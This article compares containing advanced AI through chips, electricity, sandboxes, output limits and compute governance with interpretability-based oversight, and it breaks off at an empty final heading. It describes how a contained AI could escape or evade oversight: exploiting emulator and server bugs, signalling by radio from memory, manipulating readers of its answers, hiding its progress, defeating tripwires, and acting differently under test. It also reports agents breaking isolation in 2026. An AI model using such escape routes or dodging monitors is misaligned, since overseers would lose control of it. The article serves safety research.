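# Containing advanced AI through hardware, energy and physical channels, compared with oversight by interpretability

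## Containment and interpretability: what the two approaches are

Containment and interpretability-based oversight are two approaches to keeping a highly capable AI system from doing serious harm. Containment limits what the system can affect by controlling its chips, its electricity, its network links, and the machines and people that act for it. Interpretability is a family of methods for examining an AI model's internal numbers to work out what the model represents and computes. Overseers use these methods to look for dangerous aims inside a system before it acts on them.

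For many years, theorists wrote about containing machines that nobody could yet build. Containment became a practical question in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order under which the state will consider a *kill switch*, meaning any prepared means of stopping a running AI system quickly.

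### From training to use

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It consists of *weights*, which are numbers that start out random. *Training* adjusts them a little at a time until the model's output comes close to what its developers want. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities that more than 100 participants discussed at a conference in Singapore. It divides the making of a system into design, pretraining, post-training and system integration. Pretraining usually takes the most computation and data, and much of the data is text from the web. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to shape how the model behaves.

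Developers do this in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips with fast links between them. *Compute* means the chips and the time spent using them. The chips need electricity for as long as they work, but the result is a file containing the weights. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them over a network, and the copy will run on any other large enough set of suitable chips. Controlling the data centre therefore doesn't automatically mean controlling the weights, or vice versa.

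*Inference* is running a model to get output, whether or not the model is finished. Developers run unfinished models during training and testing, often with tools, before any customer sees them. A server loads the weights into the chips' memory, turns the input into numbers and passes these through successive layers of arithmetic. The last layer yields the next piece of text, and the process repeats. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate numbers, called activations. Cutting the power stops the arithmetic but leaves the stored weight file intact.

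Text has no effect on the world until someone or something acts on it. An *agent* is a model connected to software that lets it take actions in a series of steps, such as browsing, writing files or running code. A *channel of action* is any route by which a system's output changes the world, such as a network link, a machine, a laboratory or a person. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the narrowest case, an "oracle" that acts only by answering questions. Its one channel is the person who reads the answers, and they found considerable difficulties even in this case.

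### What containment covers

Limits can be set at each point on this path. At the chip, a *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a function built into a chip or server that reports on or limits its use. Song and colleagues describe mechanisms that could report to the hardware's owner who is running what, where and how much, or that could halt a job that fails an authentication check. They say the engineering is still the main barrier. In software, a *sandbox* is a restricted environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes confinement as also including strict control of the information that crosses the boundary.

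*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes between controlling a system's options and controlling its incentives. Containment controls options, which are what the system could do if it tried. For example, running it on a computer without internet access rules out certain kinds of hacking. Incentives affect which of the available options make sense given the system's objectives. A system that is able to lie might not do so because it expects someone to catch it.

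Containment differs from *alignment*, the attempt to give a system acceptable aims and behaviour. A perfectly aligned system would need no container. Much of the attraction of containment is that it does not require knowing or controlling a system's aims, since a missing network link restricts the system whatever they are. The builders do, however, need to know roughly what the system can do to judge how strong the container must be.

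Refusing to build the system is distinct from both containment and interpretability. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) lists a legal ban on research towards superintelligence as a separate strategy, alongside "friendly" design, boxing and oracles. The more recent term for refusing to build is "capability restraint". The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort on such restraint but rejects the view that researchers should more or less give up on technical safety to pursue it. In practice, the same measure can serve both containment and restraint, since a limit on chips may confine an existing model or keep anyone from training the next one.

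### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The standard vocabulary comes from Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divides the methods of control into *capability control*, which limits what a system can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes what it wants to do. A reading-group summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, gives the main methods of the first kind:

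- Boxing restricts the system's contact with the world. In Bostrom's wording, which *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) reproduces, a boxed system acts "only through some restricted preapproved channel".
- Incentive methods arrange the environment so that cooperation pays, for instance through rewards or the prospect of punishment.
- Stunting limits the system's faculties or its information. Running it on inferior hardware is the example in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016).
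- Tripwires test the system, ideally without its knowledge, and shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

Motivation selection includes writing rules or goals directly into the system, and "domesticity", which means designing a system with narrow ambitions. Containment includes boxing and stunting through hardware limits. It excludes incentives, although Bostrom classifies them as capability control.

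Interpretability has no obvious place in this scheme, because reading a model changes neither its abilities nor its goals. It can help check whether motivation selection has worked, or it can set off a tripwire. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that the second use is difficult because overseers may have no clear idea which signs of danger to look for or how to find them, especially if the system is trying to stay hidden.

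*Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that boxing, stunting and tripwires only stall a dangerous system until someone less careful builds an unconstrained one. On that view, capability control, like slowing down research, only provides more time. This may be too pessimistic, according to the same summary, since a constrained system might still do enough useful work to help bring about a more stable situation.

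### Containment as a way to test systems

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives the most practical definition of containment. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most cognitive work as well as a person. Some commentators had been reassured that an operator can interrupt software by powering down the hardware. Babcock and colleagues define containment as the problem of making sure that this works. Its two parts are preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and keeping researchers' observations of it trustworthy during tests.

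Their example is a system whose only objective is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs that let them run arbitrary code from inside the game and set the score to $2^{31}-1$, the largest number its four-byte field will hold. But the software that passes the score to the learner may use a number with more bytes, so the system could score even higher by getting outside the game. It therefore has a reason to look for more flaws, first in the emulated console and then in the server. It needs no malice or initial interest in the outside world to do this. The example also shows that testers need to run tests to find out what the system can do, but may not be able to run them safely.

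The container that Babcock and colleagues propose has to meet six requirements. It should close unintended channels in and out, including the internet, radio interference and deleted files left on a disk. It should also keep logs and debugging data out of the system's control, support reliable checks that can shut the system down, make every run reproducible, let researchers restore the hardware to a clean state, and stop parallel tests from communicating with each other. An air gap helps with the first requirement but does not protect the integrity of the test data or the hardware. The proposal therefore relies on *defence in depth*, the use of several safeguards so that one failure does not cause harm by itself.

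Ordinary computer security mostly tries to keep intruders out. Here the untrusted party is inside, and it is the thing the operators want to use. The nearest established practice is the study of malicious software in isolation, and Babcock and colleagues borrow tools from it, but they judge none of them adequate as it stands. A year later Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, reported that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they had looked at had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. Graphics chips, on which most AI runs, add a difficulty of their own, because their driver software is complicated and needs low-level access to the machine. In one respect the container's builders are better off than ordinary defenders. They choose what the system learns from, so hiding the details of the defences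 from it is more feasible than keeping secrets about a product in public use. (Outside intruders remain a threat too, as anyone who steals the weights has taken the system out of its container.)

The 2017 guidelines sort containment measures by cost. Light containment, such as firewalls and software sandboxes, is cheap and convenient. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware or independent real-time supervision, adds modest costs. Heavy containment might restrict a system to a few yes-or-no answers or put its data centre in a very inaccessible place. Babcock and colleagues expect developers in a competitive race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.

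They also say that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". They want to use it to test and develop systems with more robust properties, such as value learning and corrigibility. A system with value learning learns what people value and furthers it. A corrigible system helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. A system with both properties would not need a container, but they think developers are very unlikely to get it right on the first try. This claim for containment is more modest than the one critics usually attack, which is that people could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely. Containing a system for testing is easier, at least while the system is not yet superintelligent.

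### Reading a model and testing its behaviour

Most safety evaluation today is behavioural. Testers give a model inputs, some of them designed to make it fail, and record what it does, without needing access to the weights. But they see only the situations they thought to set up, and a system may recognise a test. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that a system that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. By 2025, according to Song and colleagues, researchers had already observed existing systems behaving differently depending on whether they inferred that they were in a simulation.

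Interpretability is meant to get round this by examining how the model arrives at its output. One of its simplest tools is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. Researchers run the model on examples with and without the property, record the activations, and fit the classifier to tell the two sets apart, then apply it to new cases. They hope that a model that gives a reassuring answer for deceptive reasons will have different internal activity from one that gives the same answer honestly. Whether it does remains an open empirical question. In 2025, Song and colleagues still listed beating "black-box baselines" (methods that use only inputs and outputs) as a research goal.

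Many recent models write a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning they produce before they answer or act, which is a third kind of evidence between the other two. An overseer can read it directly, but it is text the model has written, not a record of the underlying computation. Song and colleagues cite models that presented a logical argument for an answer they had chosen from a hint, such as the correct option always being "B". *Monitorability* is how reliably an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

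### Preventing, stopping and knowing

People who say they want AI "under control" may mean that a system should be unable to take some action, that operators should be able to stop the action once it has begun, or that someone should find out if the system is dangerous. Safeguards for one of these goals can do little for the others.

Containment directly prevents harmful actions. A system with no route to a laboratory cannot order anything from it, whatever its goals and whether or not anyone suspects it. Control over chips and electricity also lets operators stop a system, provided that the system cannot reach the switch and somebody uses it in time. But containment alone does not reveal a system's goals, so operators cannot tell whether a model that has never tried to escape is waiting for a better opportunity.

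Interpretability directly provides only knowledge about a system. When a probe flags deception, the developer learns something important, but a person or a mechanism must still act on the flag to stop anything, using some control over what the system runs on or can reach.

Containment and interpretability overlap in the use of tripwires. Babcock and colleagues distinguish *technical* tripwires, which monitor how a program executes, for example whether it has modified itself, from *semantic* ones, which respond to the content of its thoughts or plans. In 2017 they did not think it feasible to design semantic tripwires, because the algorithms of real AGI mostly did not exist yet. A probe wired to an automatic shutdown would be a semantic tripwire. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes a method that does not require reading the system's thoughts. It uses an inner sandbox deliberately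 made weak enough that any system with close to dangerous capabilities could break out, which would quickly lead to a shutdown.

Semantic tripwires depend on containment, because a system with full control of its hardware could remove the tripwire, or study it and work around it. The system could also falsify the record of its computation. Babcock and colleagues require that a programmer who inspects the system's state see the computation it actually performed. Even with containment, developers may ignore or switch off a tripwire that they think is giving false alarms.

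## The argument that a more intelligent system cannot be contained

Many writers on AI risk hold that containment must fail once a system is far more intelligent than its keepers. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against *superintelligence*, meaning a system that far exceeds the best human minds. The case rests on four premises:

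1. A useful system has at least one output that affects the world.
2. A system that pursues a goal has reason to resist limits on what it can do.
3. A more capable system finds routes that its keepers did not foresee.
4. A single escape may be irreversible.

If all four premises hold, the keepers must stop every escape attempt, because the system needs to succeed only once. Each premise is plausible, but none of the last three holds for every system, and the first leaves more room for containment than it seems to.

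### Testing the premises

Total isolation would make an AI system safe but useless. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues give the example of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A system locked in one would give its owners none of the benefits they built it for. A useful system therefore needs an output, but its keepers still have many options for what that output can carry and who receives it. For example, they could allow only a one-word answer to a mathematician instead of a live network connection. Unintended outputs are more worrying. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) mentions research on how a computer could send radio signals by writing data to its own memory in a particular pattern.

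The claim that a system would resist limits comes from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Steve Omohundro made an influential early case for it in 2008. Barrett and Baum (2016) summarise the argument in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision*, writing that even the goal of playing chess well could be unsafe, because the system might hoard the world's resources to play a better game.

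But having a goal isn't enough to make a system seek resources. An ordinary chess program has a goal, in the sense that it picks moves that lead to a win, yet it never tries to get more computers because it considers only moves on the board. Omohundro's argument applies to systems that make plans about the real world and whose goals depend on what happens there. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* reports an argument that even a system that only answers questions is goal-directed, since it has to select the few correct beliefs from the many incorrect ones. That may be true, but selecting beliefs is closer to picking chess moves than to acquiring resources. This reply to Omohundro is much weaker for agents, which developers build to plan and act in the world.

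Ordinary computer security supports the premise about unforeseen routes. Even people can outsmart most firewalls, as Turchin points out, and the Stuxnet virus got into Iranian infrastructure on a flash drive. Still, intelligence only helps a system find holes that exist. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) state in *Provably safe systems* that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. A system must also become capable enough to find the holes, which Turchin argues is harder inside a box than people assume. A boxed system hiding its progress can use only methods that it can already invent and that observers won't notice. Building a model of itself, for example, would more than double its computation.

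Whether an escape is irreversible depends on what escapes. Yampolskiy's claim that people will get only one chance is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and he allows that they may get several attempts at easier cases. Barrett and Baum draw a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that combine to cause an accident, and find six that must all hold before a superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Self-improvement up to superintelligence must be possible, someone must build a system capable of it, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the system safe goals must also fail, the system must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it. They don't estimate the probability of any of these conditions. In their model, containment fails only when the system gains enough of an advantage to take over the world, so leaving a sandbox doesn't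 count as a failure. If a system escapes but is far from having that advantage, people may be able to stop it and learn from the accident.

So far, the four premises make containment look difficult but not impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." The premises support at most the second meaning. Yampolskiy wants to establish the first, and he complains that nobody has published a proof that control is possible either.

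### A proof from computability theory

The best-known attempt at an impossibility proof is the one that Alfonseca and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2016 and published in revised form as a journal article in 2021. It builds on the *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. The proof shows that a perfect detector of harm would be such a procedure:

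1. Suppose someone has written $\mathrm{Harm}(R, D)$, which always finishes and always answers correctly whether running program $R$ on input $D$ will harm humans.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program, $\mathrm{HaltHarm}(T, I)$, which first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can harm nobody, and then runs a procedure that does harm people.
3. $\mathrm{HaltHarm}$ reaches the harmful procedure only if $T$ finishes. It therefore harms humans exactly when $T$ halts on $I$.
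4. Ask $\mathrm{Harm}$ about $\mathrm{HaltHarm}$. The answer also settles whether $T$ halts on $I$. Since this works for every $T$ and $I$, $\mathrm{Harm}$ would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Nobody can write $\mathrm{Harm}$.

This part of the argument is correct and is a special case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

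To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. They also assume that the program's input, the state of the world, can include anything such a machine could take as input. Predicting what the system will do would then involve predicting what any possible program will do.

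The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge soon disputed this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It argued that engineers want to know about particular programs, and that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER added that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, yet hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle.

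Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. *Formal verification*, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as some used in train scheduling. They think a system this restricted would be no use against epidemics or climate change. They also use the "busy beaver" problem to show how fast checking gets harder. A busy beaver is the simple machine that, for a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols before it stops. The best five-state machine they knew of ran for 47,176,870 steps, and the best six-state machine for more than $10^{36534}$. CSER is right about the logic, because the theorem does not rule out checking a program designed to be checked, but it also concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

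The result is also limited by its definition of containment. A system counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A gatekeeper who refuses every program that lacks a sound proof of safety never lets a harmful program through, but also turns away many harmless ones, and so fails the definition. The theorem rules out a gatekeeper who never makes either kind of mistake, but not one whose only mistakes are refusing harmless programs. The 2021 article adds a passage, absent from the preprint, which concludes that approximate methods leave, at best, an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", a considerably weaker claim than the one in the title.

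The theorem counts against perfect inspection at least as much as against perfect containment. $\mathrm{Harm}$ is an inspector, since it must examine a program and predict what the program will do. An air gap blocks harmless and harmful messages alike, so it requires no prediction. By Rice's theorem, no method of reading programs can decide for every possible program whether it will ever deceive anyone. Interpretability researchers can still answer finite questions, such as whether a certain pattern of activity occurs while a model processes a given text, by running the computation and checking. But no general method can give them a guarantee about everything an arbitrary system might do later. This limit also applies if the inspector is another AI, as Alfonseca and colleagues note.

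### Running only what comes with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a scheme based on *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will meet a stated specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A chip would check the proof and run the code only if the proof was valid. Secure hardware would make similar checks before a drone could fly or a DNA synthesiser could operate.

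The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write the code and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker. Its intentions would not matter, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem.

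Neural networks are hard to fit into this plan. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily. They would use networks for learning, and one of their two routes to ordinary code is *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to recover the algorithms inside a network. On that route, the strictest form of containment proposed depends on a very ambitious form of interpretability. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a case where this worked, which the speaker calls a toy example. An automated method turned a network's solution to an addition task into Python code, and the researchers then proved the code correct for all numbers, including those outside the training data.

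A more basic objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified that the landing software would not fail because of bugs, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. The essay cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80%.

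Biology is harder still. The essay argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation modeled one minimal cell for 20 simulated minutes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates the gap at something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

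A reader's comment published with the *Limitations* essay argues that it attacks the wrong target, because proving that a synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens requires no model of the human body. This is a fair objection, and it also applies to a chip that provably rejects unapproved code. But such proofs guarantee only the specific properties they cover. A list of pathogens leaves out the ones nobody has thought of, and a proof that a program never opens a network connection would not cover radio signals from the computer's memory unless the model included them. Tegmark and Omohundro's open challenges include putting bounds on the error that comes from treating a physical device as a computation. AI that is better at proving theorems will find more proofs, but that alone won't show that the model matches the device.

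### How much a short answer can carry

Keepers can also restrict a system's output without proving that the system is safe. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) describes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, but even this system could use open-ended answers to manipulate its readers. Yampolskiy proposed a stricter version the same year that gives only yes-or-no answers. Alfonseca and colleagues mention this restriction as a possible defence against such manipulation.

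The benefit of short answers is easiest to see by counting messages. An answer of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ forms, so 20 bits allow

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

distinct messages. A page of 3,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30 symbols, allows $30^{3000}$, or about $10^{4431}$. Most of those pages are gibberish. But even if sensible English carries only one bit per character, about $10^{903}$ remain.

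The operators could list a million candidate drugs in advance and let the system reply only with a position on the list. This would prevent it from using its reply to make an argument or supply software. People could also review every possible answer before asking the question, which they could not do if the system could reply with a page of text. At a minute per answer, the review would take about two years of round-the-clock work.

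However, the limit has to apply to all the answers together, because a system could spread a message across them. Fifty answers of 20 bits carry 1,000 bits in total, which allows about $10^{301}$ different sequences. The keepers would probably also want to reset the system after each question.

A short answer can still be unsafe. Turchin retells a story from Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, in which an AI changes the composition of toothpaste because it has calculated that this will lower human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems. The choice of a new ingredient fits easily into 20 bits. Turchin thinks a thin output channel may add some safety, but not much. How much it adds probably depends on whether people can check the answer before acting on it. For example, they can test a candidate drug, at least for the effects they think to look for.

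Limiting a system to short answers also makes it much less useful. A twenty-bit answer can identify a drug but can't explain why it works. Mathematics is a partial exception. If a system writes a long proof that only a mechanical checker reads, people learn one bit, whether the proof is valid, and that bit may be very valuable. But few of the problems people want AI to solve have answers a machine can check this way.

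### Turchin's layers

Turchin relies on defence in depth, and models his system on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. The innermost level is an AI whose design makes it fail safely. Around it are limits on self-improvement and monitors for a *treacherous turn*, Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative turns against its owners. The next level is isolation from the outside world, and the last consists of measures to stop a system that has already escaped. Turchin lists more than 50 ideas and believes that together they could give a relatively high probability of holding a human-level system. (This assumes that the measures fail independently of each other.)

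Turchin gives isolation about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent system and puts more weight on catching the treacherous turn early. He argues that a system can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so for a brief period an observer could read the decision. That period might last only a millisecond, and it helps only if the observer can read the system's thoughts at all. Turchin notes that the internal processes of most current neural networks are opaque.

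He would also limit how much the system is used. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions without one is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. Over 100,000 questions, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. A developer could keep to 1,000 questions if it used the system only for a few very hard scientific problems, but not if it sold access to the public.

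Turchin's layers of defence are meant to keep a system from becoming a superintelligence, and he does not expect them to hold one. He guesses that a system with the ability of about ten people working together would be both useful and containable, while one above the level of a thousand people could break most of the defences. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet, based on how many people a boss typically manages in a small organisation, and accepts that nobody knows at what level self-improvement becomes easy. He also estimates that the full system would cost billions of dollars and, like Babcock and colleagues, doubts that competing developers would build it.

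## Control through computing hardware

*Compute governance* is meant to overcome developers' reluctance to build strong containers by regulating the chips. Governments and chipmakers can limit who gets the chips, where they are, how many work together and perhaps what they run, without the AI developer's agreement.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, was the first full statement of the case for controlling AI through computing hardware. Making an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so people can copy and share them, often without anyone noticing. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are detectable, since a large cluster fills a building and uses a great deal of electricity, and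 excludable, since a seller can refuse to supply them. Chips are also countable, so a rule can specify a number of chips or calculations.

Few firms make advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC depends on a handful of toolmakers, such as ASML in the Netherlands. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, note that only dozens of highly advanced factories produce the chips.

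All of this is much truer of a hundred thousand chips than of eight.

### Training needs a cluster, but use may need only a server

Suppose that a training run takes $10^{26}$ operations (single multiplications or additions), and that a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. The run lasts

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

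or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips it would last nearly eight years, and with one server of eight chips, 990 years. Finishing within a year takes about 8,000 chips.

Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. If the model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. A single server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold that with room to spare and run a copy. The cluster that trained the model could run 12,500 copies at once.

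Hardware controls restrict the training of AI models far more effectively than their use. A limit on chips that prevents a training run would barely hinder someone who already has the model's weights and wants to run one copy. It would still restrict how many copies that person could run, which matters more if the danger comes from thousands of copies doing research or attacking computers together than if one copy can do the damage.

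Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the same distinction. They separate restrictions on training, inference and post-training, and say that measures aimed at training become much less relevant once somebody has trained a dangerous system.

### Finding out where a chip is

Location verification is the hardware-enabled mechanism closest to wide use. Satellite navigation is a poor way to do it. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, people can fake the signals, which often can't get through the walls of a data centre anyway. The usual proposal is to time a message instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a signature that only its own secret key can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time $t$, the chip's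 distance $d$ from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 750 km away. Mainland China is well over 1,500 km away, so the chip isn't there. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further off than it is.

Real networks are slower and less direct than a beam of light, so the limit is looser. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for such checks, gives a median of about 60 miles. Either accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but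 not which side of a nearby border it is on.

The same essay describes a working prototype on the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. A small team of software engineers without special expertise built it in a few weeks from readily available software. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues had given hardware-based location tracking their lowest readiness rating, defined as lacking "even functional prototypes". That rating now looks too pessimistic for simple timing checks, although a check that can resist an owner equipped to tamper with the hardware is harder to build.

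In 2025 Nvidia also introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software that customers install on their servers to send readings from the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. On 30 November 2026 the company said that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the single cluster in the example above. Nvidia gave no start date, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* it has not disclosed any penalties.

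The software can't switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to work against smuggling while it was voluntary, because an operator could decline to install it. The new requirement removes that choice for one group of customers. Smugglers still won't install it, but a regulator that knows which chips should be reporting has reason to send an inspector when one stops.

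A more basic limit of location verification is that an AI system's weights can leave over the network while the chips stay where they should be. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. A firm can rent computing power abroad without importing any components. Partly for this reason, the US Commerce Department introduced rules on remote access on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

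### Checking, metering and linking chips

*Attestation* is a way to verify a chip's identity and configuration. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its internal software and settings, signs it with the secret key, and sends it to a verifier, who compares it with the expected value. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already uses attestation on the company's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, to confirm that the parts are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration.

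A regulator would want to know more than this, because genuine chips with the right settings can carry out an illegal training run as well as a legal one. To tell them apart, the chip would also have to record how many operations it did, or take fingerprints of the weights as they change, so that an inspector could compare the record with what the developer had declared. Nvidia's description of its product doesn't include this fuller kind of attestation, which would still only stop an illegal run if someone acted on the report.

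*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales, Smith et al., 2024) examines a chip that works only while it has a valid licence from whoever holds the signing key. The licence could cover a fixed quantity of computation, after which the chip would stop. In the example above, each chip contributes $10^{21}$ operations, so a licence for that amount would last 29 days at full speed. A smuggler could get no more computation than that from a stolen chip, even by keeping it offline.

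This is one of the few mechanisms that would limit use as well as training, because the counter runs down no matter what the chip is doing. For the same reason, it can't single out dangerous work, so a hospital's software would also stop if the licence didn't arrive. It also works only if the owner cannot reset the counter. As far as public sources show, the scheme is still only a proposal.

Kulp and colleagues also considered limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange intermediate results constantly, over very fast connections. A chip could be built to exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of partners, such as the other seven in its server. This would make large training runs very slow but leave most ordinary use unaffected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related function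 that checks how a cluster is put together and could cap the number of connected chips. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting connections at the level of the data centre, where inspectors can look at the cables, but they give controls built into the chip their lowest rating.

The most ambitious proposal, also still a design, is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or "FlexHEG", which Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues set out in a 2024 interim report. A separate processor next to the AI chip would monitor the chip's activity and check it against a set of rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. Since the rules are software, whoever controls them could change them as the risks changed. For example, a device that at first only counted operations could later enforce a limit on cluster size. In principle, several governments could each hold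 part of the key, so that none could change the rules alone. But the processor needs access to enough information to detect forbidden work, and the enclosure has to resist tampering for years while the owner has the device.

### Nvidia's Sentry

Most of these mechanisms protect outsiders from the chip's owner, but Sentry is supposed to protect the owner from the AI. Nvidia announced it in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which agents got round security controls while trying to finish their tasks.

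Sentry backs up OpenShell, a software sandbox that denies an agent all access by default, then grants access to particular files, tools and networks. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request. It can let an agent read from a service but not write to it, and it hides the real passwords from the agent. Nvidia's *OpenShell* page also describes a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check that a set of permissions stays within the operator's boundaries. This resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme on a small, practical scale, and it has the same limit, because the proof covers only the permissions included in the model of the system.

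The hardware layer runs on BlueField-4, a networking processor separate from the chips that run the agents. It can inspect requests and responses, verify an agent's identity and cut off its communication. Nvidia claims the processor can isolate an agent within milliseconds, even if the agent has taken over the host computer. This separation improves on a sandbox alone, because an agent that breaks out of the sandbox still has to get past a device that doesn't share the host's operating system.

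Sentry enforces limits that someone has already set, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. Some coverage called it a kill switch, including the headline of Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, though the article's text describes the device as a safety net and not a universal off switch. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* notes that the operator decides which actions are allowed, and that it is still unclear whether the system can reliably recognise problematic behaviour. A careless developer can set loose rules, and Sentry won't cover a stolen copy of the model running on someone else's server.

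### The Chip Security Act

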